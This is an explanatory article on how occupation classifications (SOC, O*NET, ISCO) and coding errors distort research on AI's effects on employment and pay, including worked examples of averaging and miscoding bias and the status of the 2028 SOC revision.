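# How occupation classifications distort measurement of AI's economic effects

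## Occupation codes, task lists and where AI research uses them

An occupation classification is an official list that sorts the jobs in an economy into groups of similar work and gives each group a number, called an occupation code. Governments keep these lists so that figures from separate surveys, such as nurses' pay from one and nurses' ages from another, refer to the same groups of workers. The US list is the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). A companion database from the Labor Department, the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), describes what people under each code do, mostly through short task statements.

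Researchers who estimate how artificial intelligence affects jobs, pay and output rely heavily on occupation codes and task lists. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 of them used O*NET data. (They wrote the review for the O*NET program, where Lewis works, so the selection may favor studies that use O*NET.) A finding such as "lawyers are more exposed to AI than roofers" therefore depends partly on AI and partly on how a committee divided up work for purposes other than tracking a technology.

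### How the SOC sorts jobs

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issues the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), and every federal agency that publishes occupational statistics must use it. The first version dates from 1977 and the current one from 2018. The next is due in 2028. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, the 2018 version has four levels, each nested in the one above.

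| Level | Number of groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major group | 23 | 19-0000 Life, Physical, and Social Science Occupations |
| Minor group | 98 | 19-1000 Life Scientists |
| Broad occupation | 459 | 19-1010 Agricultural and Food Scientists |
| Detailed occupation | 867 | 19-1011 Animal Scientists |

The digits of an occupation code show its place in the hierarchy, so a researcher with too few survey answers from animal scientists can drop the last digit and work with agricultural and food scientists instead.

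In the SOC, a job is the set of activities one person performs, and it is often unique to that person. An occupation is a group of jobs that share certain defining tasks. The first sentence of each SOC definition lists the duties everyone in the occupation must perform, and a later "may" sentence lists duties only some perform. So a "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse" is classified under Registered Nurses, 29-1141, together with nurses on very different wards.

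Occupation codes group workers mainly by the work they do. Job titles matter only as clues, and licensed and unlicensed people who do the same work normally share a code. Some codes also depend on education. A physician assistant, for example, must have graduated from an accredited program.

Each job gets exactly one code, although many people do work that fits two. Under the coding guidelines, the worker gets the code that requires the highest skill, and time spent only breaks ties. Someone who manages salespeople but spends most of her week selling is coded as a sales manager if managing takes more skill. This is a problem for estimating what share of her work AI could do, because the code can describe the smaller part of her week.

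People whose work fits no listed occupation go into a residual code, which ends in 9 and has "All Other" in its title. Residual codes exist partly because the SOC lists an occupation only if the Bureau or the Census Bureau can collect and report data on it. There is no fixed minimum size, so a small occupation concentrated in one industry may qualify while a larger one scattered across the economy does not.

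### Who assigns the codes

In household surveys, a clerk or a program outside the workplace chooses the occupation code. The Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, asks people for their occupation and a very brief description of their main duties, and the coder usually cannot go back to ask what they meant. In business surveys, employers report what their workers do and coders can often call back, so these surveys support finer distinctions between occupations.

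The most detailed occupation data come from employers. Age, education and other facts about workers come mainly from household surveys, which use coarser occupation codes. A study of whether AI hurts young workers in one narrow occupation needs detailed occupation codes and workers' ages together.

Job advertisements have no official occupation code. Ahmadi and colleagues (2024), in a study that Putka and colleagues reviewed, collected 1,128 advertisements that mentioned ChatGPT. They matched each advertised title to the closest O*NET title by comparing the text, then used a machine-learning classifier for the rest. Staff at public job centers choose codes for employers' job orders using a search tool built on O*NET. All these methods sometimes assign the wrong code, which blurs the differences between occupations that researchers are trying to measure.

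Most other countries either use the International Labour Organization's International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) or can translate their own codes into it. The current version, ISCO-08, has 436 groups at its most detailed level, about half as many as the SOC. ISCO and O*NET can describe an occupation in similar terms. The ISCO definition copied in World of Taxonomy's *2512 Software Developers* includes modifying software to correct errors or adapt it to new hardware, which is also one of O*NET's tasks for developers. But ISCO describes each occupation in a paragraph and does not rate how important each task is. Researchers outside the United States therefore often borrow O*NET's ratings through a crosswalk, a table that translates codes from one classification into another.

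### What O*NET adds

O*NET starts from the detailed occupations of the SOC and splits some of them further. Customs and Border Protection Officers, for instance, have the O*NET code 33-3051.04, a subdivision of the SOC code for police patrol officers. O*NET has 1,016 titles, and the program collects data for 923 of them. Version 31.0, released in August 2026, contains 18,838 task statements, or about 20 per occupation. Earlier research used slightly different lists; version 30.2, from February 2026, had 18,796 task statements.

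Each O*NET task statement belongs to one occupation. When accountants and office managers both prepare reports, O*NET has two differently worded statements with nothing in the text to link them. Analysts link similar tasks across occupations by connecting them to 2,087 detailed work activities, which are grouped into 332 intermediate activities and then into 41 general ones, such as "Working with Computers". A few people can judge the 41 general activities in an afternoon or two, while judging nearly 19,000 tasks takes many people or a language model. But the general activities are too broad to distinguish a programmer's computer work from a data-entry clerk's.

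Most of the ratings come from workers. The Department of Labor draws a random sample of businesses, and their employees in the targeted occupations use standard questionnaires to rate how relevant and important each task is and how often they do it. Occupational experts supply the answers for some occupations, and they do so more often now. O*NET (2024) asked for approval to use them more because fewer businesses and employees were responding. Analysts, job postings and machine-learning models fill in other parts of the database.

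O*NET decides whether to keep a task on an occupation's list by its relevance, which is roughly the share of respondents who say the task is part of their job. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, the minimum relevance rose from 10% to 25% in version 29.0, released in August 2024. An occupation's official description can therefore still include a task that three quarters of its workers never do. Such variation among workers is one form of within-occupation heterogeneity, meaning differences in tasks, exposure or use of AI among people who share a code. O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) says the program's estimates should help users tell occupations apart but may miss finer differences between industries within the same occupation.

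The descriptions also differ in age. The program updates occupations in rotation. It updated about 100 a year with new answers from workers or experts over most of its history, but only 78 in August 2025, according to O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance*. At 100 a year, a full round of 923 takes more than nine years. The August 2026 release was unusually large, with new data from workers and experts for 208 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?*. O*NET also reports that all 923 occupations had updates in 2025, but an update can be as small as a revised job title or a new piece of software. Anyone who wants to know whether a task list predates ChatGPT has to look up the date for that occupation.

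### An occupation as a bundle of tasks

O*NET suits AI research well because economists already thought of an occupation as a bundle of tasks. In older models, labour was a single input that technology made more or less productive. The task framework divides production into separate tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, lay out the standard version. Suppose a worker earns a wage w per hour and completes a(t) units of task t in that time, while a machine costs r per hour and completes b(t) units. The firm gives task t to the machine if

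r / b(t) < w / a(t).

People and machines compete to do each task, but they depend on each other across tasks because the firm needs every task done to make its product. A car needs brakes, however well its chassis is welded. As AI improves, b(t) rises for some tasks and machines take them over, while the others stay with people and may become more valuable.

Whether replacing a worker with a machine on a task is good news depends on how much cheaper the machine is. Suppose a clerk who earns $40 an hour checks four invoices an hour, so each check costs $10. If software does it for $9.50, the firm switches, the clerk loses the task, and the economy gains 50 cents per invoice. Economists call this "so-so automation". If the software does it for 10 cents, the saving may be large enough to lower prices, raise sales and create work elsewhere in the firm. New tasks may also appear that only people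 can do, at least at first.

To turn this into an estimate, researchers need a list of tasks for each occupation and a weight for each task. The natural weight is the task share, the fraction of working time spent on the task. O*NET provides the task list, importance ratings and a seven-step scale of how often workers do each task, but not the hours spent on each, so researchers have to infer the task shares.

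Much confusion in public debate comes from using exposure, adoption, displacement and productivity interchangeably. Exposure is the degree to which AI could speed up or do an occupation's tasks. Adoption is the share of workers or firms that actually use AI for a given purpose. Displacement is a loss of employment or hiring because AI does work that people did. Productivity is output per hour of work.

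High exposure does not always lead to adoption, and adoption does not always lead to job loss. A firm may reject excellent invoice software because its auditors refuse to accept it, or it may adopt the software and keep the clerk, who then spends her time chasing late payers. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, exposure measures cover only whether automation is technically feasible, and leave out the legal, economic and social conditions that determine whether and how fast it happens. Felten and colleagues (2021), who built one of the most widely used exposure indexes, likewise wrote that they were "agnostic about whether or when AI will augment or replace human labor".

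### Where the code enters a study of AI

Most studies assign an exposure score to each occupation code. People or language models judge the occupation's tasks one at a time, and the researchers combine these judgments into one number, which they apply to everyone with that code.

Researchers then use the code to merge data sets that have nothing else in common. O*NET contains no names, wages or layoffs, and the Current Population Survey contains no task ratings, but both contain occupation codes. According to Putka and colleagues, Fossen and Sorgner (2019) attached three existing occupation scores to people in the Current Population Survey and estimated how the scores related to job changes and pay growth. They used each person's occupation code in place of data on what that person did at work.

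Economists also use occupation codes to test whether AI has reduced hiring, by counting workers or job advertisements in each code and comparing the codes exposed to AI with the rest. Alekseeva and colleagues (2021) did a version of this with job postings, calculating the share in each SOC occupation that asked for at least one AI skill. The count for a code can fall because employers cut jobs, or because a reorganization gave the same people new titles and a different code.

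Since 2025 researchers have also used the lists to label conversations with AI systems. Handa and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude into O*NET's tasks. Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) similarly labeled conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot using the 332 intermediate work activities. These labels describe the conversation, and the user's occupation remains a guess, because a student who asks for help with a programming assignment can get the same label as a professional developer.

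### One software developer, from title to statistic

A woman who writes payment software for an insurance company might have the job title Software Engineer in her contract. O*NET OnLine, the public website for the O*NET database, lists that title among ten that workers commonly report under Software Developers, code 15-1252. The first two digits stand for Computer and Mathematical Occupations, and the last digit distinguishes developers from software testers, whose code is 15-1253.

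Her classification depended heavily on her title. If the same company had hired her as a Java Developer, a coder who went by the title would have put her in a neighbouring occupation, because O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers* lists "Java Developer" as an example. In the official scheme, programmers write code from specifications that developers draw up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* even states that writing code is not developers' "primary responsibility", which would surprise many software engineers, though it adds that some developers do write code themselves. Median pay in May 2025 was $135,980 a year for developers and $100,390 for programmers.

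She can hold both codes at once. Her employer may report her to a business survey as a developer, while she tells a household survey that she "writes Java" and is coded as a programmer.

As of mid-2026, the profile for her code, 15-1252, lists 17 tasks. Some fit her well, such as modifying existing software to correct errors and analyzing what users need. Others probably do not, such as coordinating the installation of systems, choosing hardware configurations and training users on new equipment. Only one task names programming as an activity, and it groups programming with testing and documentation. None mentions AI, though AI coding tools may well be the biggest change in her work week. The 17 tasks are linked to 18 detailed work activities, including "Design software applications" and "Teach others to use computer equipment or hardware".

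Suppose raters decide that AI could greatly speed up 12 of the 17 tasks. The simplest score is then 12 divided by 17, or 71%. (These numbers are invented, and published scores use more elaborate weights.) Two of the 17 statements describe almost the same task, supervising programmers and other technical staff. If the raters decided that AI could not greatly speed up supervision, and O*NET had merged the two statements into one, the score would be 12 divided by 16, or 75%, even though neither her work nor AI had changed.

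The final step is to combine the exposure score with an employment count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the number of software developers at 1,717,800 in 2025. About 29% of them worked in computer systems design and related services, 11% in finance and insurance, and 10% for software publishers. A headline such as "1.7 million developer jobs are highly exposed to AI" comes from applying a score based on one list of 17 tasks to all of these people, whether they build games, maintain a bank's old systems or spend their days in meetings.

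### Why researchers keep using the lists

The most obvious reason researchers use occupation codes and task lists is that anyone can get them. O*NET is free to download under an open licence, and the SOC manual is public, so one team can rerun another team's calculation or swap in a different score. All the major federal sources of occupational data have produced comparable figures since the 2000 version of the SOC, so researchers can merge a score built from task statements with wages from one survey and education from another. The codes also cover everything from roofers to judges, in the public sector, private firms and the military. This breadth matters because a study that covers only occupations where AI use is already common is weak evidence about the economy as a whole.

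Job advertisements are the obvious alternative to O*NET. As Putka and colleagues acknowledge, they are more up to date than most of O*NET and show differences between jobs that share an occupation code. But employers write them to attract applicants, whereas O*NET surveys people who do the job, and no common standard governs how fully advertisements describe the work.

Researchers may well come to depend more on O*NET. Putka and colleagues propose that O*NET publish AI scores, drawn from 16 possible indexes, with several language models as raters. Some indexes would rate individual tasks, skills or job advertisements, and others would rate whole occupations. If the program adopts the proposal, a researcher who downloads the task list for software developers would also get an official AI score.

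## How averaging and miscoding bias an estimate

An exposure score assigned by occupation code can be wrong about a worker in two ways. The score is an average, so it misstates the exposure of anyone whose work differs from the occupation's norm. The code may also be wrong, which gives the worker the average score of an occupation she does not work in. Wrong codes usually bias the estimated effect of AI toward zero. Averaging often causes no bias, but when it does, it can hide an effect completely.

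### Giving every worker the average

Let x be a worker's true exposure, between 0 and 1, and y an outcome such as her pay growth in percent. Suppose the effect of exposure is a straight line:

y = a + bx + e

Here b is the effect researchers want to know, and e collects everything else that moves her pay. A researcher who knows only X, the mean exposure in her occupation, can write x = X + d, where d is her distance from that mean. Putting this into the equation gives

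y = a + bX + (bd + e)

so the distance d ends up in the noise. Within every occupation the distances add up to zero, which makes them unrelated to X. A regression, which fits a line through the data, therefore still finds b on average. Statisticians call this kind of mistake Berkson error.

Giving everyone in an occupation its average exposure can still produce the right estimate. Suppose each 0.1 of exposure lowers pay growth by half a point. Two clerks with exposures of 0.4 and 0.8 lose 2 and 4 points, or 3 on average. Two nurses with exposures of 0.1 and 0.3 lose 0.5 and 1.5 points, or 1 on average. A researcher who assigns 0.6 to both clerks and 0.2 to both nurses finds a 2-point difference in pay growth across a 0.4 difference in exposure. That is half a point per 0.1, which is the true effect, even though all four people have the wrong score.

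The estimate is less precise because the noise now includes bd. The researcher needs more workers to tell a real effect from chance, so a small sample can easily yield "no significant effect" even when the effect is real.

Random mistakes in the score itself have a different effect. If raters misjudge an occupation's mean by a random amount u, the estimated slope shrinks to b times Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u)), where Var is the variance. If the variance of u is a quarter of the variance of true exposure, the estimate shrinks by a fifth. Published scores probably contain both kinds of error, because they are averages that people or language models had to estimate.

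For Berkson error to be harmless, X must also be the mean exposure of the workers in the study. Suppose a researcher studies workers under 25, whose exposure in every occupation is 1.2 times the published mean because they do more of the routine work. The estimated slope is then 1.2b, which is 20% too large.

### When the average misleads

The algebra assumes that the outcome changes linearly with exposure. Suppose there are three invented occupations with 1,000 workers each. In occupation A, 500 workers have exposure 0.8 and 500 have 0.2. In B, everyone has exposure 0.5, and in C, everyone has 0.58. If jobs with exposure above 0.6 shrink by 10% and the rest don't change, A loses 50 jobs, or 5%, while B and C lose none. Ranking the occupations by average exposure would still put A at the bottom, tied with B at 0.5, and C at the top.

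Such a threshold is plausible. A firm may keep a clerk when software does a tenth of her work and let her go once it does nine tenths. Even without a threshold, averaging distorts the estimate if the effect is nonlinear in exposure. If the loss is 10x² percent, where x is exposure, A loses 3.4% and B loses 2.5%. The 0.9-point difference is 10 times the variance of exposure within A. A researcher who knew both the mean and the variance could correct for it, but the published score is usually just the mean. The same arithmetic applies inside a single job, where exposure can be spread evenly over the tasks or concentrated in a few of them.

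Opposite changes within an occupation code can also cancel out. Suppose a code covers 500 junior and 500 senior workers, and AI leads firms to employ 10% fewer juniors and 10% more seniors. The total stays at 1,000, so a study of the code's headcount finds no effect. More data of the same kind would only make that estimate of zero more precise.

Average pay in an occupation can even rise because low-paid workers lose their jobs. If 50 people in an occupation earn $20 an hour and 50 earn $40, the average is $30. If ten of the $20 workers lose their jobs, the average rises to about $31, even though nobody got a raise.

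### What a wrong code does

Miscoding mixes people from different occupations under one code. Suppose a survey has equal numbers of exposed and unexposed workers, and coders put a fraction m of each group into the other. Write E and U for the true outcomes of the exposed and unexposed workers. The people coded as exposed then have an average outcome of (1 − m)E + mU, and the people coded as unexposed have mE + (1 − m)U. Subtracting one from the other gives

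measured gap = (1 − 2m)(E − U)

Suppose pay fell for 30% of exposed workers and 10% of the others, a true gap of 20 points. If 10% of the workers in each recorded group belong in the other, the survey shows 28% and 12%, a gap of 16 points. If half of them do, the codes are no better than random and the gap disappears. This shrinkage is called attenuation. Bergin (2013), in *Job Changes and Wage Changes*, describes it in surveys that misrecord who changed jobs, and finds that correcting for it substantially changes the estimated effect of a job change on pay.

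Miscoding can bias estimates for small occupations much more. Suppose only 1,000 of 10,000 workers are exposed and coders still misclassify 10% of each group. The exposed code then contains 900 people who belong there and 900 who do not, and the measured gap is about 10 points instead of 20. But if coders wrongly move 100 people out of the exposed code and 100 into it, the measured gap is 17.8 points. The bias therefore depends on both the overall error rate and the pattern of errors.

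Attenuation shrinks a gap toward zero without reversing it, and it cannot make a large effect look like a precise zero unless the codes are nearly useless. A researcher who knows the miscoding rate m can correct for the attenuation by dividing the estimated gap by 1 − 2m.

### How often surveys get the code wrong

*Accuracy of Response in Labor Market Surveys* (Mellow and Sider, 1983), an early check of survey answers, compared workers' responses to a January 1977 supplement to the Current Population Survey with reports from their employers. Both sides reported a wage in 3,612 pairs. Economists have since interpreted such checks as showing that up to 20% of workers are assigned the wrong occupation, even on a list of only about ten broad groups. But employers also make mistakes, so a mismatch does not prove that the survey was wrong.

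The same caution applies to a Dutch comparison with much worse results. *Measurement Error in Occupational Coding*, by Belloni, Brugiavini and colleagues, used software to recode written job descriptions from a survey of older people. The new codes differed from the survey's original codes for 33.7% of last jobs and 40% of current jobs at the broadest level of ISCO, the international classification. The paper treats these rates as a lower bound on miscoding because vague answers had been dropped, but that seems too strong, since some of the disagreements must be the software's mistakes.

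In *Confused about Careers?*, Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers (2025) estimate coding errors without knowing anyone's true occupation. Before 1994, the Current Population Survey asked people to describe their job every month, and coders classified each answer separately. Since then, if someone reports the same employer and the same activities, the survey normally keeps their previous code. Recorded month-to-month occupation switching fell by more than 80% after the change, so most of the earlier "switchers" had evidently stayed in the same occupation but been given a different code.

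Researchers can estimate the error rate from such false moves. With two equal-sized occupations and an error rate of 10%, a person who never moves appears to switch whenever exactly one of two codes is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues tabulated the apparent moves of people who had stayed in their occupations, then took the matrix square root of that table to get the chance that coders mistake each occupation for each other one. The same method gave closely matching estimates for another household survey that changed its questions in 1986.

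On average about 10% of workers had the wrong code among 13 broad groups, and about 13% at the next level of detail. The errors were far from uniform:

| True occupation | Correctly coded | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 94.0% | Administrative support (1.1%) |
| Professional specialties | 93.3% | Managers (2.2%) |
| Administrative support | 90.6% | Managers (3.5%) |
| Managers | 86.1% | Administrative support (4.3%) |
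| Technicians | 84.3% | Professional specialties (5.5%) |
| Laborers | 79.0% | Machine operators (5.0%) |

Confusing managers with administrative staff is a problem for AI research because administrative jobs include much of the record-keeping that receives the highest exposure scores.

These estimates assume that errors depend only on the true occupation, that coders are right more than half the time in each occupation, and that for any two occupations, equal numbers of people are miscoded in each direction. The data come from the 1980s and 1990s, so today's error rates may differ.

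Miscoding may distort exposure scores even though coders mostly confuse similar jobs, which have similar scores. Speer (2016), in *How bad is occupational coding error?*, found that using task measures such as O*NET's reduced the error only a little. Uncorrected data overstated occupation switching by about 90%, and by 75% when he measured moves by how much the tasks changed. Estimates that used task measures to explain outcomes were 15–20% too small, roughly what the two-group formula gives for an error rate between 7.5% and 10%.

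Speer treated every recorded occupation change as real if the person had changed employers, and nearly every one as false if they had not. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues find that both rules are often wrong. They estimate that correcting for miscoding lowers yearly switching among about 330 detailed occupations from about 45% to 22%, which is close to Speer's figure. But they also estimate that people who have been with their employer for more than a year make over three quarters of the real switches. They find that about 20% of apparent moves are false even between occupations with very different tasks.

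Miscoding is probably worst when people change jobs, which is when researchers studying AI most need accurate codes. The Current Population Survey still assigns a fresh code when someone changes employer or reports new duties, and again when people return to the survey after an eight-month break. A bookkeeper who loses her job to software and finds another one could therefore be given a wrong code for the new job.

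### Codes that split and merge

Crosswalks add errors even when every original code is right. Suppose a classification splits an old code into Q, with exposure 0.7, and R, with exposure 0.3. Older records do not show which workers would have gone into Q and which into R. Giving everyone the average exposure produces Berkson error again and may do little harm. Putting everyone in Q because it is the larger part miscodes all the R workers.

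A common compromise is to divide the old total in fixed proportions, but this can erase the effect under study. Suppose occupation Q has 600 workers and occupation R has 400, and AI then cuts Q to 540 while R grows to 460. The total is still 1,000, so a fixed 60:40 split gives 600 and 400 again and shows no change.

When a researcher merges occupation codes, the merged occupation's exposure score depends on how she weights the original ones. If one occupation has 900 workers and a score of 0.3, and another has 100 workers and a score of 0.7, the merged score is 0.34 when she weights by workers and 0.5 when she averages the two scores. Many studies have to merge codes. For example, Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues combined several occupations to link their survey codes to O*NET.

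Comparisons between countries also pick up differences in how national statistical offices code jobs. *Validating occupational coding indexes for use in multicountry surveys* compares the coding indexes of 20 offices because coding in multicountry surveys is "mostly a black box". If two offices put the same job title under different ISCO codes, their countries may appear to differ in AI exposure only because of the coding.

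### Errors related to exposure

The errors discussed so far are unrelated, or nearly unrelated, to exposure. Errors that are related to exposure can bias the estimate in either direction.

Raters can rank occupations correctly and still bias the estimate. The simplest case is when they exaggerate the differences between occupations. If true exposures run from 0.4 to 0.6 and the published scores from 0.3 to 0.7, the scores are spread twice as widely, so the estimated effect per point is half the true effect. If cautious raters instead compress a true range of 0.2 to 0.8 into 0.35 to 0.65, the estimated effect is double the true effect.

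New job titles can cause a related error. When a firm retitles its staff and the new title falls under a different code, the old code's headcount shrinks even though nobody has left. This can bias estimates of AI's effects because firms are most likely to retitle staff in the occupations that AI changes most. The result depends heavily on how coders, including payroll companies such as ADP, assign codes to new titles.

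Measures of actual AI use have a harder problem, because firms don't adopt AI at random. Lee (2026), in *Position*, points out that firms deploy AI where they expect the highest returns, and that labour shortages or rising wages can prompt them to invest in it. Suppose AI cuts jobs by 4% in an occupation, but the firms that adopt it are expanding and would otherwise have added 6%. A researcher could wrongly attribute the resulting 2% growth to AI. If the adopters are instead struggling firms trying to save money, and falling sales would have cost them 6% of their jobs anyway, she could wrongly attribute the whole 10% loss to AI. Logs from a single AI system have a similar weakness, because the people who choose that system may differ from others in their occupation. Lee also warns that turning task scores into occupation scores leads researchers to predict too much displacement in some jobs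 and too little reorganization in others, though he does not estimate by how much.

### Who gains and who loses inside an occupation

Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, argue that two workers with identical exposure in the same occupation can fare in opposite ways, because automation changes which of their skills the job rewards. If so, exposure doesn't determine how a worker fares even when it is measured well, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed.

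In their model a worker must do all the tasks in her occupation that machines do not. She divides her time among them in fixed proportions set by the occupation. Her pay, in logarithms, is

w = μ + A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + … + ε

where μ is a term common to the occupation, each A is the share of her time that goes to a task, each s is her skill at that task, and ε is random variation. (A change of 0.10 in w is a change in pay of about 10%.)

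When a machine takes over a task, its time share falls to zero and the others grow in proportion. Freund and Mann (2026), in slides on a newer version of the model, give the example of a job whose time shares are 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. If a machine takes the first task, the rest become 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. Leaving out random variation, the worker's pay changes by

change in w = change in μ + A* × (S − s*)

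Here A* is the share of time the automated task used to take, s* is the worker's skill at it, and S is her average skill at the remaining tasks, weighted by the new time shares. The change in μ is the same for everyone in the occupation. It combines the loss from handing work to machines, the gain from cheaper production, and any change in the price of what the occupation makes.

Suppose two lawyers each spend 20% of their time processing documents. One is a document specialist, with a skill of 1.0 at documents and 0.5 at everything else. The other is good with clients, with a skill of 0.3 at documents and 0.8 at everything else. If software takes over the documents and μ does not change, the specialist's pay changes by 0.2 × (0.5 − 1.0), a fall of about 10%, and the other's changes by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.3), a rise of about 10%. The average for lawyers hardly changes. Both lawyers have the same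 exposure, A*, which scales the change from the shift in tasks, but the direction of that change depends on their skills.

To quantify this, Freund and Mann needed to know people's skills at each task, which no survey records. They grouped the O*NET tasks into 38 types and had a language model write time diaries for 93 occupation groups. They then inferred skills from the pay and job choices of 6,033 Americans between 1979 and 2018. For instance, economists and software engineers both write code, but economists also write prose. If someone has done both jobs, her pay as an engineer shows her coding skill, and her pay as an economist then shows how well she writes.

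In the 2025 version, AI fully automates one type of task, processing and analyzing records, while the price of each occupation's output stays fixed. Average pay rises in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks, but the people who held those jobs beforehand lose on average. The best record-processors leave for jobs that pay them less, those who are better with customers stay and earn more, and newcomers who had avoided the job because of the paperwork enter and gain the most. An economist who looked only at the occupation's average pay would conclude that AI had been good for financial clerks.

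The 2026 version lets prices adjust and automates part of every type of task, in line with its exposure score. Moderate exposure now raises the pay of an occupation's original workers on average, and high exposure lowers it. The largest gains and losses are both among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Some of the people who lose are stuck in their occupations because the jobs they would otherwise move to have changed in the same way. People with strong analytical skills do worse than people with manual skills, and low earners gain slightly more than high earners.

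Who loses in the model therefore depends on the scenario, so neither scenario is a sound basis for advising a particular clerk. In both, outcomes vary widely within exposed occupations, which follows from the wage equation whenever people in the same job have different strengths.

The size of that spread is less certain. The 2025 model has no costs of changing occupation, and only 18% of its workers stay in the same occupation from one year to the next, against 63% in the survey. Freund and Mann acknowledge that this probably overstates how specialized people are. Miscoding may bias the estimate in the opposite direction. A worker who stays in her occupation but is given the wrong code appears to earn the same pay in a different one, which makes her look more versatile than she is. Because such errors make some stayers look like switchers, the true share of stayers is probably above 63%.

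The model also gives everyone in an occupation group the same time shares. Its two lawyers are good at different things but both spend a fifth of the week on documents, whereas real lawyers also differ in how they divide their time.

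## Jobs the classifications do not yet list

Some of the jobs that AI has created have no code of their own in the SOC. This differs from a coding error, such as recording a manager as a clerk, because the coder has no correct code to choose. The SOC covers all work done for pay or profit, so someone who writes prompts or labels training data still gets a code, but it is either a residual code or one for an older occupation. The employment totals include these workers but don't show that their jobs are new.

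### How a job gets its own code

The SOC Policy Committee, with members from 18 federal agencies and offices, advises the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on which occupations the SOC should list. OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024), the notice that opened the current revision, lists the committee's requirements for a new occupation.

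To be listed, a new occupation must have workers whom federal surveys can identify, and its work must differ enough from that of existing occupations. It should also be easy to translate into the 2018 codes, so that statistics continue without a break. Continuity became a formal principle only in the 2018 revision. It is easiest to preserve when a new occupation splits off from a single old one. A job that draws people from software, writing and statistics disrupts the data series for all three.

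The committee asks people who propose an occupation to describe the duties that everyone in it performs, the frequent duties that only some perform, and what sets the work apart from similar occupations. It also asks which job titles are in use, how many people do the work, in which industries, and what training, licences, tools and professional associations go with it.

There is rarely enough evidence to give a very new job its own occupation code. After two years, the job may have no licence or professional association, and its title may vary from firm to firm. Nobody knows how many people do it because no survey has a code for it, and those statistics would be the best evidence for adding one.

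The committee disregards how many comments favor a proposal, how important the workers are perceived to be, and uses of the SOC outside statistics, such as regulation. This weakens some of the public arguments for AI codes. *Unlocking The Future Of Work by Updating Federal Job Classifications*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, lists large language model engineers among the roles that the SOC omits or describes too coarsely. The memo argues largely from hiring and career pathways, which are unlikely to persuade the committee. Its proposal to test new codes in pilots with state workforce agencies is more promising, since a pilot could show whether coders can distinguish these workers from others.

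The SOC grows slowly under these rules. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of detailed occupations rose from 662 in 1977 to 867 in 2018, an average of five a year. The 2018 revision added a net 27 occupations, and many of its changes were in computing and health care.

### The 2028 revision

The committee began work in December 2023. The Office of Management and Budget published its notice on June 12, 2024, and took comments for two months. It planned to finish the revision by the start of 2027, for use in data for 2028 onward.

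In its notice, the committee asked for comment on a few specific occupations, none of them AI jobs. It included public safety telecommunicators (who answer emergency calls) and care workers because members of Congress had raised them. It also asked for views on merging some production occupations. Anyone could propose other occupations, and the American Educational Research Association asked for a code for education researchers.

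Under the schedule in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, the committee was to work on its first recommendations through 2025. These would then be published for comment in a second notice, and the final list would be published in a third notice in 2027. The committee was still reviewing comments in September 2025, according to the bureau's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025). The schedule gives no date for the second notice, and neither the notice nor the recommendations appear to have come out by early December 2026.

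The Bureau had planned to publish the final structure in spring 2027. If the second notice came out in January with another two-month comment period, the committee would have only a few weeks to finish its work. The structure could miss the spring target and still be ready for 2028. Nobody outside the government can yet say whether the new SOC will list any AI occupations. After 2028, the government plans to consider revisions only every ten years, so a job left out of this revision may have to wait until 2038.

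The process can take more than a decade, as it did for data scientists. The title spread through technology companies around 2008, and the occupation got its own code in the 2018 SOC. The Bureau's employer survey combined data scientists with "mathematical science occupations, all other" until it first reported them separately for May 2021. If the 2028 codes follow the same schedule, the first separate employer figures for a new AI occupation would describe 2031.

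The United Kingdom also revises its own SOC about every ten years, and is at an earlier stage of revision. The Office for National Statistics ran a consultation from February to May 2026 and summarized the 111 responses in August (ONS, 2026). Respondents wanted more detail on emerging work, including AI and cybersecurity, and less reliance on "not elsewhere classified" groups, the British residual codes. They also wanted data to stay comparable over time, which every new code makes harder.

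Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) plans to publish proposals for one major group at a time between autumn 2026 and spring 2029, and to revise each after feedback. Users may therefore see a draft of the British computing codes well before the whole list is ready, whereas the American committee publishes its recommendations together. ONS will create a group when the number of job titles has grown significantly and merge groups that have shrunk, as long as each group has enough people for usable statistics. For a few years around 2030, researchers comparing AI jobs in the two countries will probably have to translate between lists of different ages.

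### Where prompt engineers and data annotators go

A prompt engineer writes and tests instructions for a language model. If she also builds the software around the prompts, coders will probably put her under Software Developers. If she writes prompts that produce advertisements, they may put her with marketing specialists or writers. If no listed occupation seems to fit, they use a residual code such as Computer Occupations, All Other (15-1299).

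Coders can reasonably assign prompt engineers to any of several existing codes, so the occupation ends up scattered across them. This makes a separate code harder to justify, because the committee that revises the classification must believe that coders could identify these workers consistently. The committee also has good reason to be cautious, because a job title can be fashionable for three years and then disappear, leaving its code nearly empty until the next revision.

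Data annotators, who label images or rate a model's answers, are a much larger group. *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), a blog post by the AI company Cohere, states that O*NET has "no discrete categories for data workers". Cohere offers no evidence, but the statement is correct in the narrow sense that none of the 867 SOC occupations is specifically for people who label data. Official statistics may still include these workers under other occupations.

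An annotator who draws boxes around pedestrians in photographs might be coded under Data Entry Keyers, or under the residual code for office support workers. A radiologist who labels scans as part of her hospital job is still coded as a radiologist, because her code is based on the most skilled part of her work. Someone who writes "AI trainer" on a survey form could be coded as a training specialist, the occupation for people who run courses for employees.

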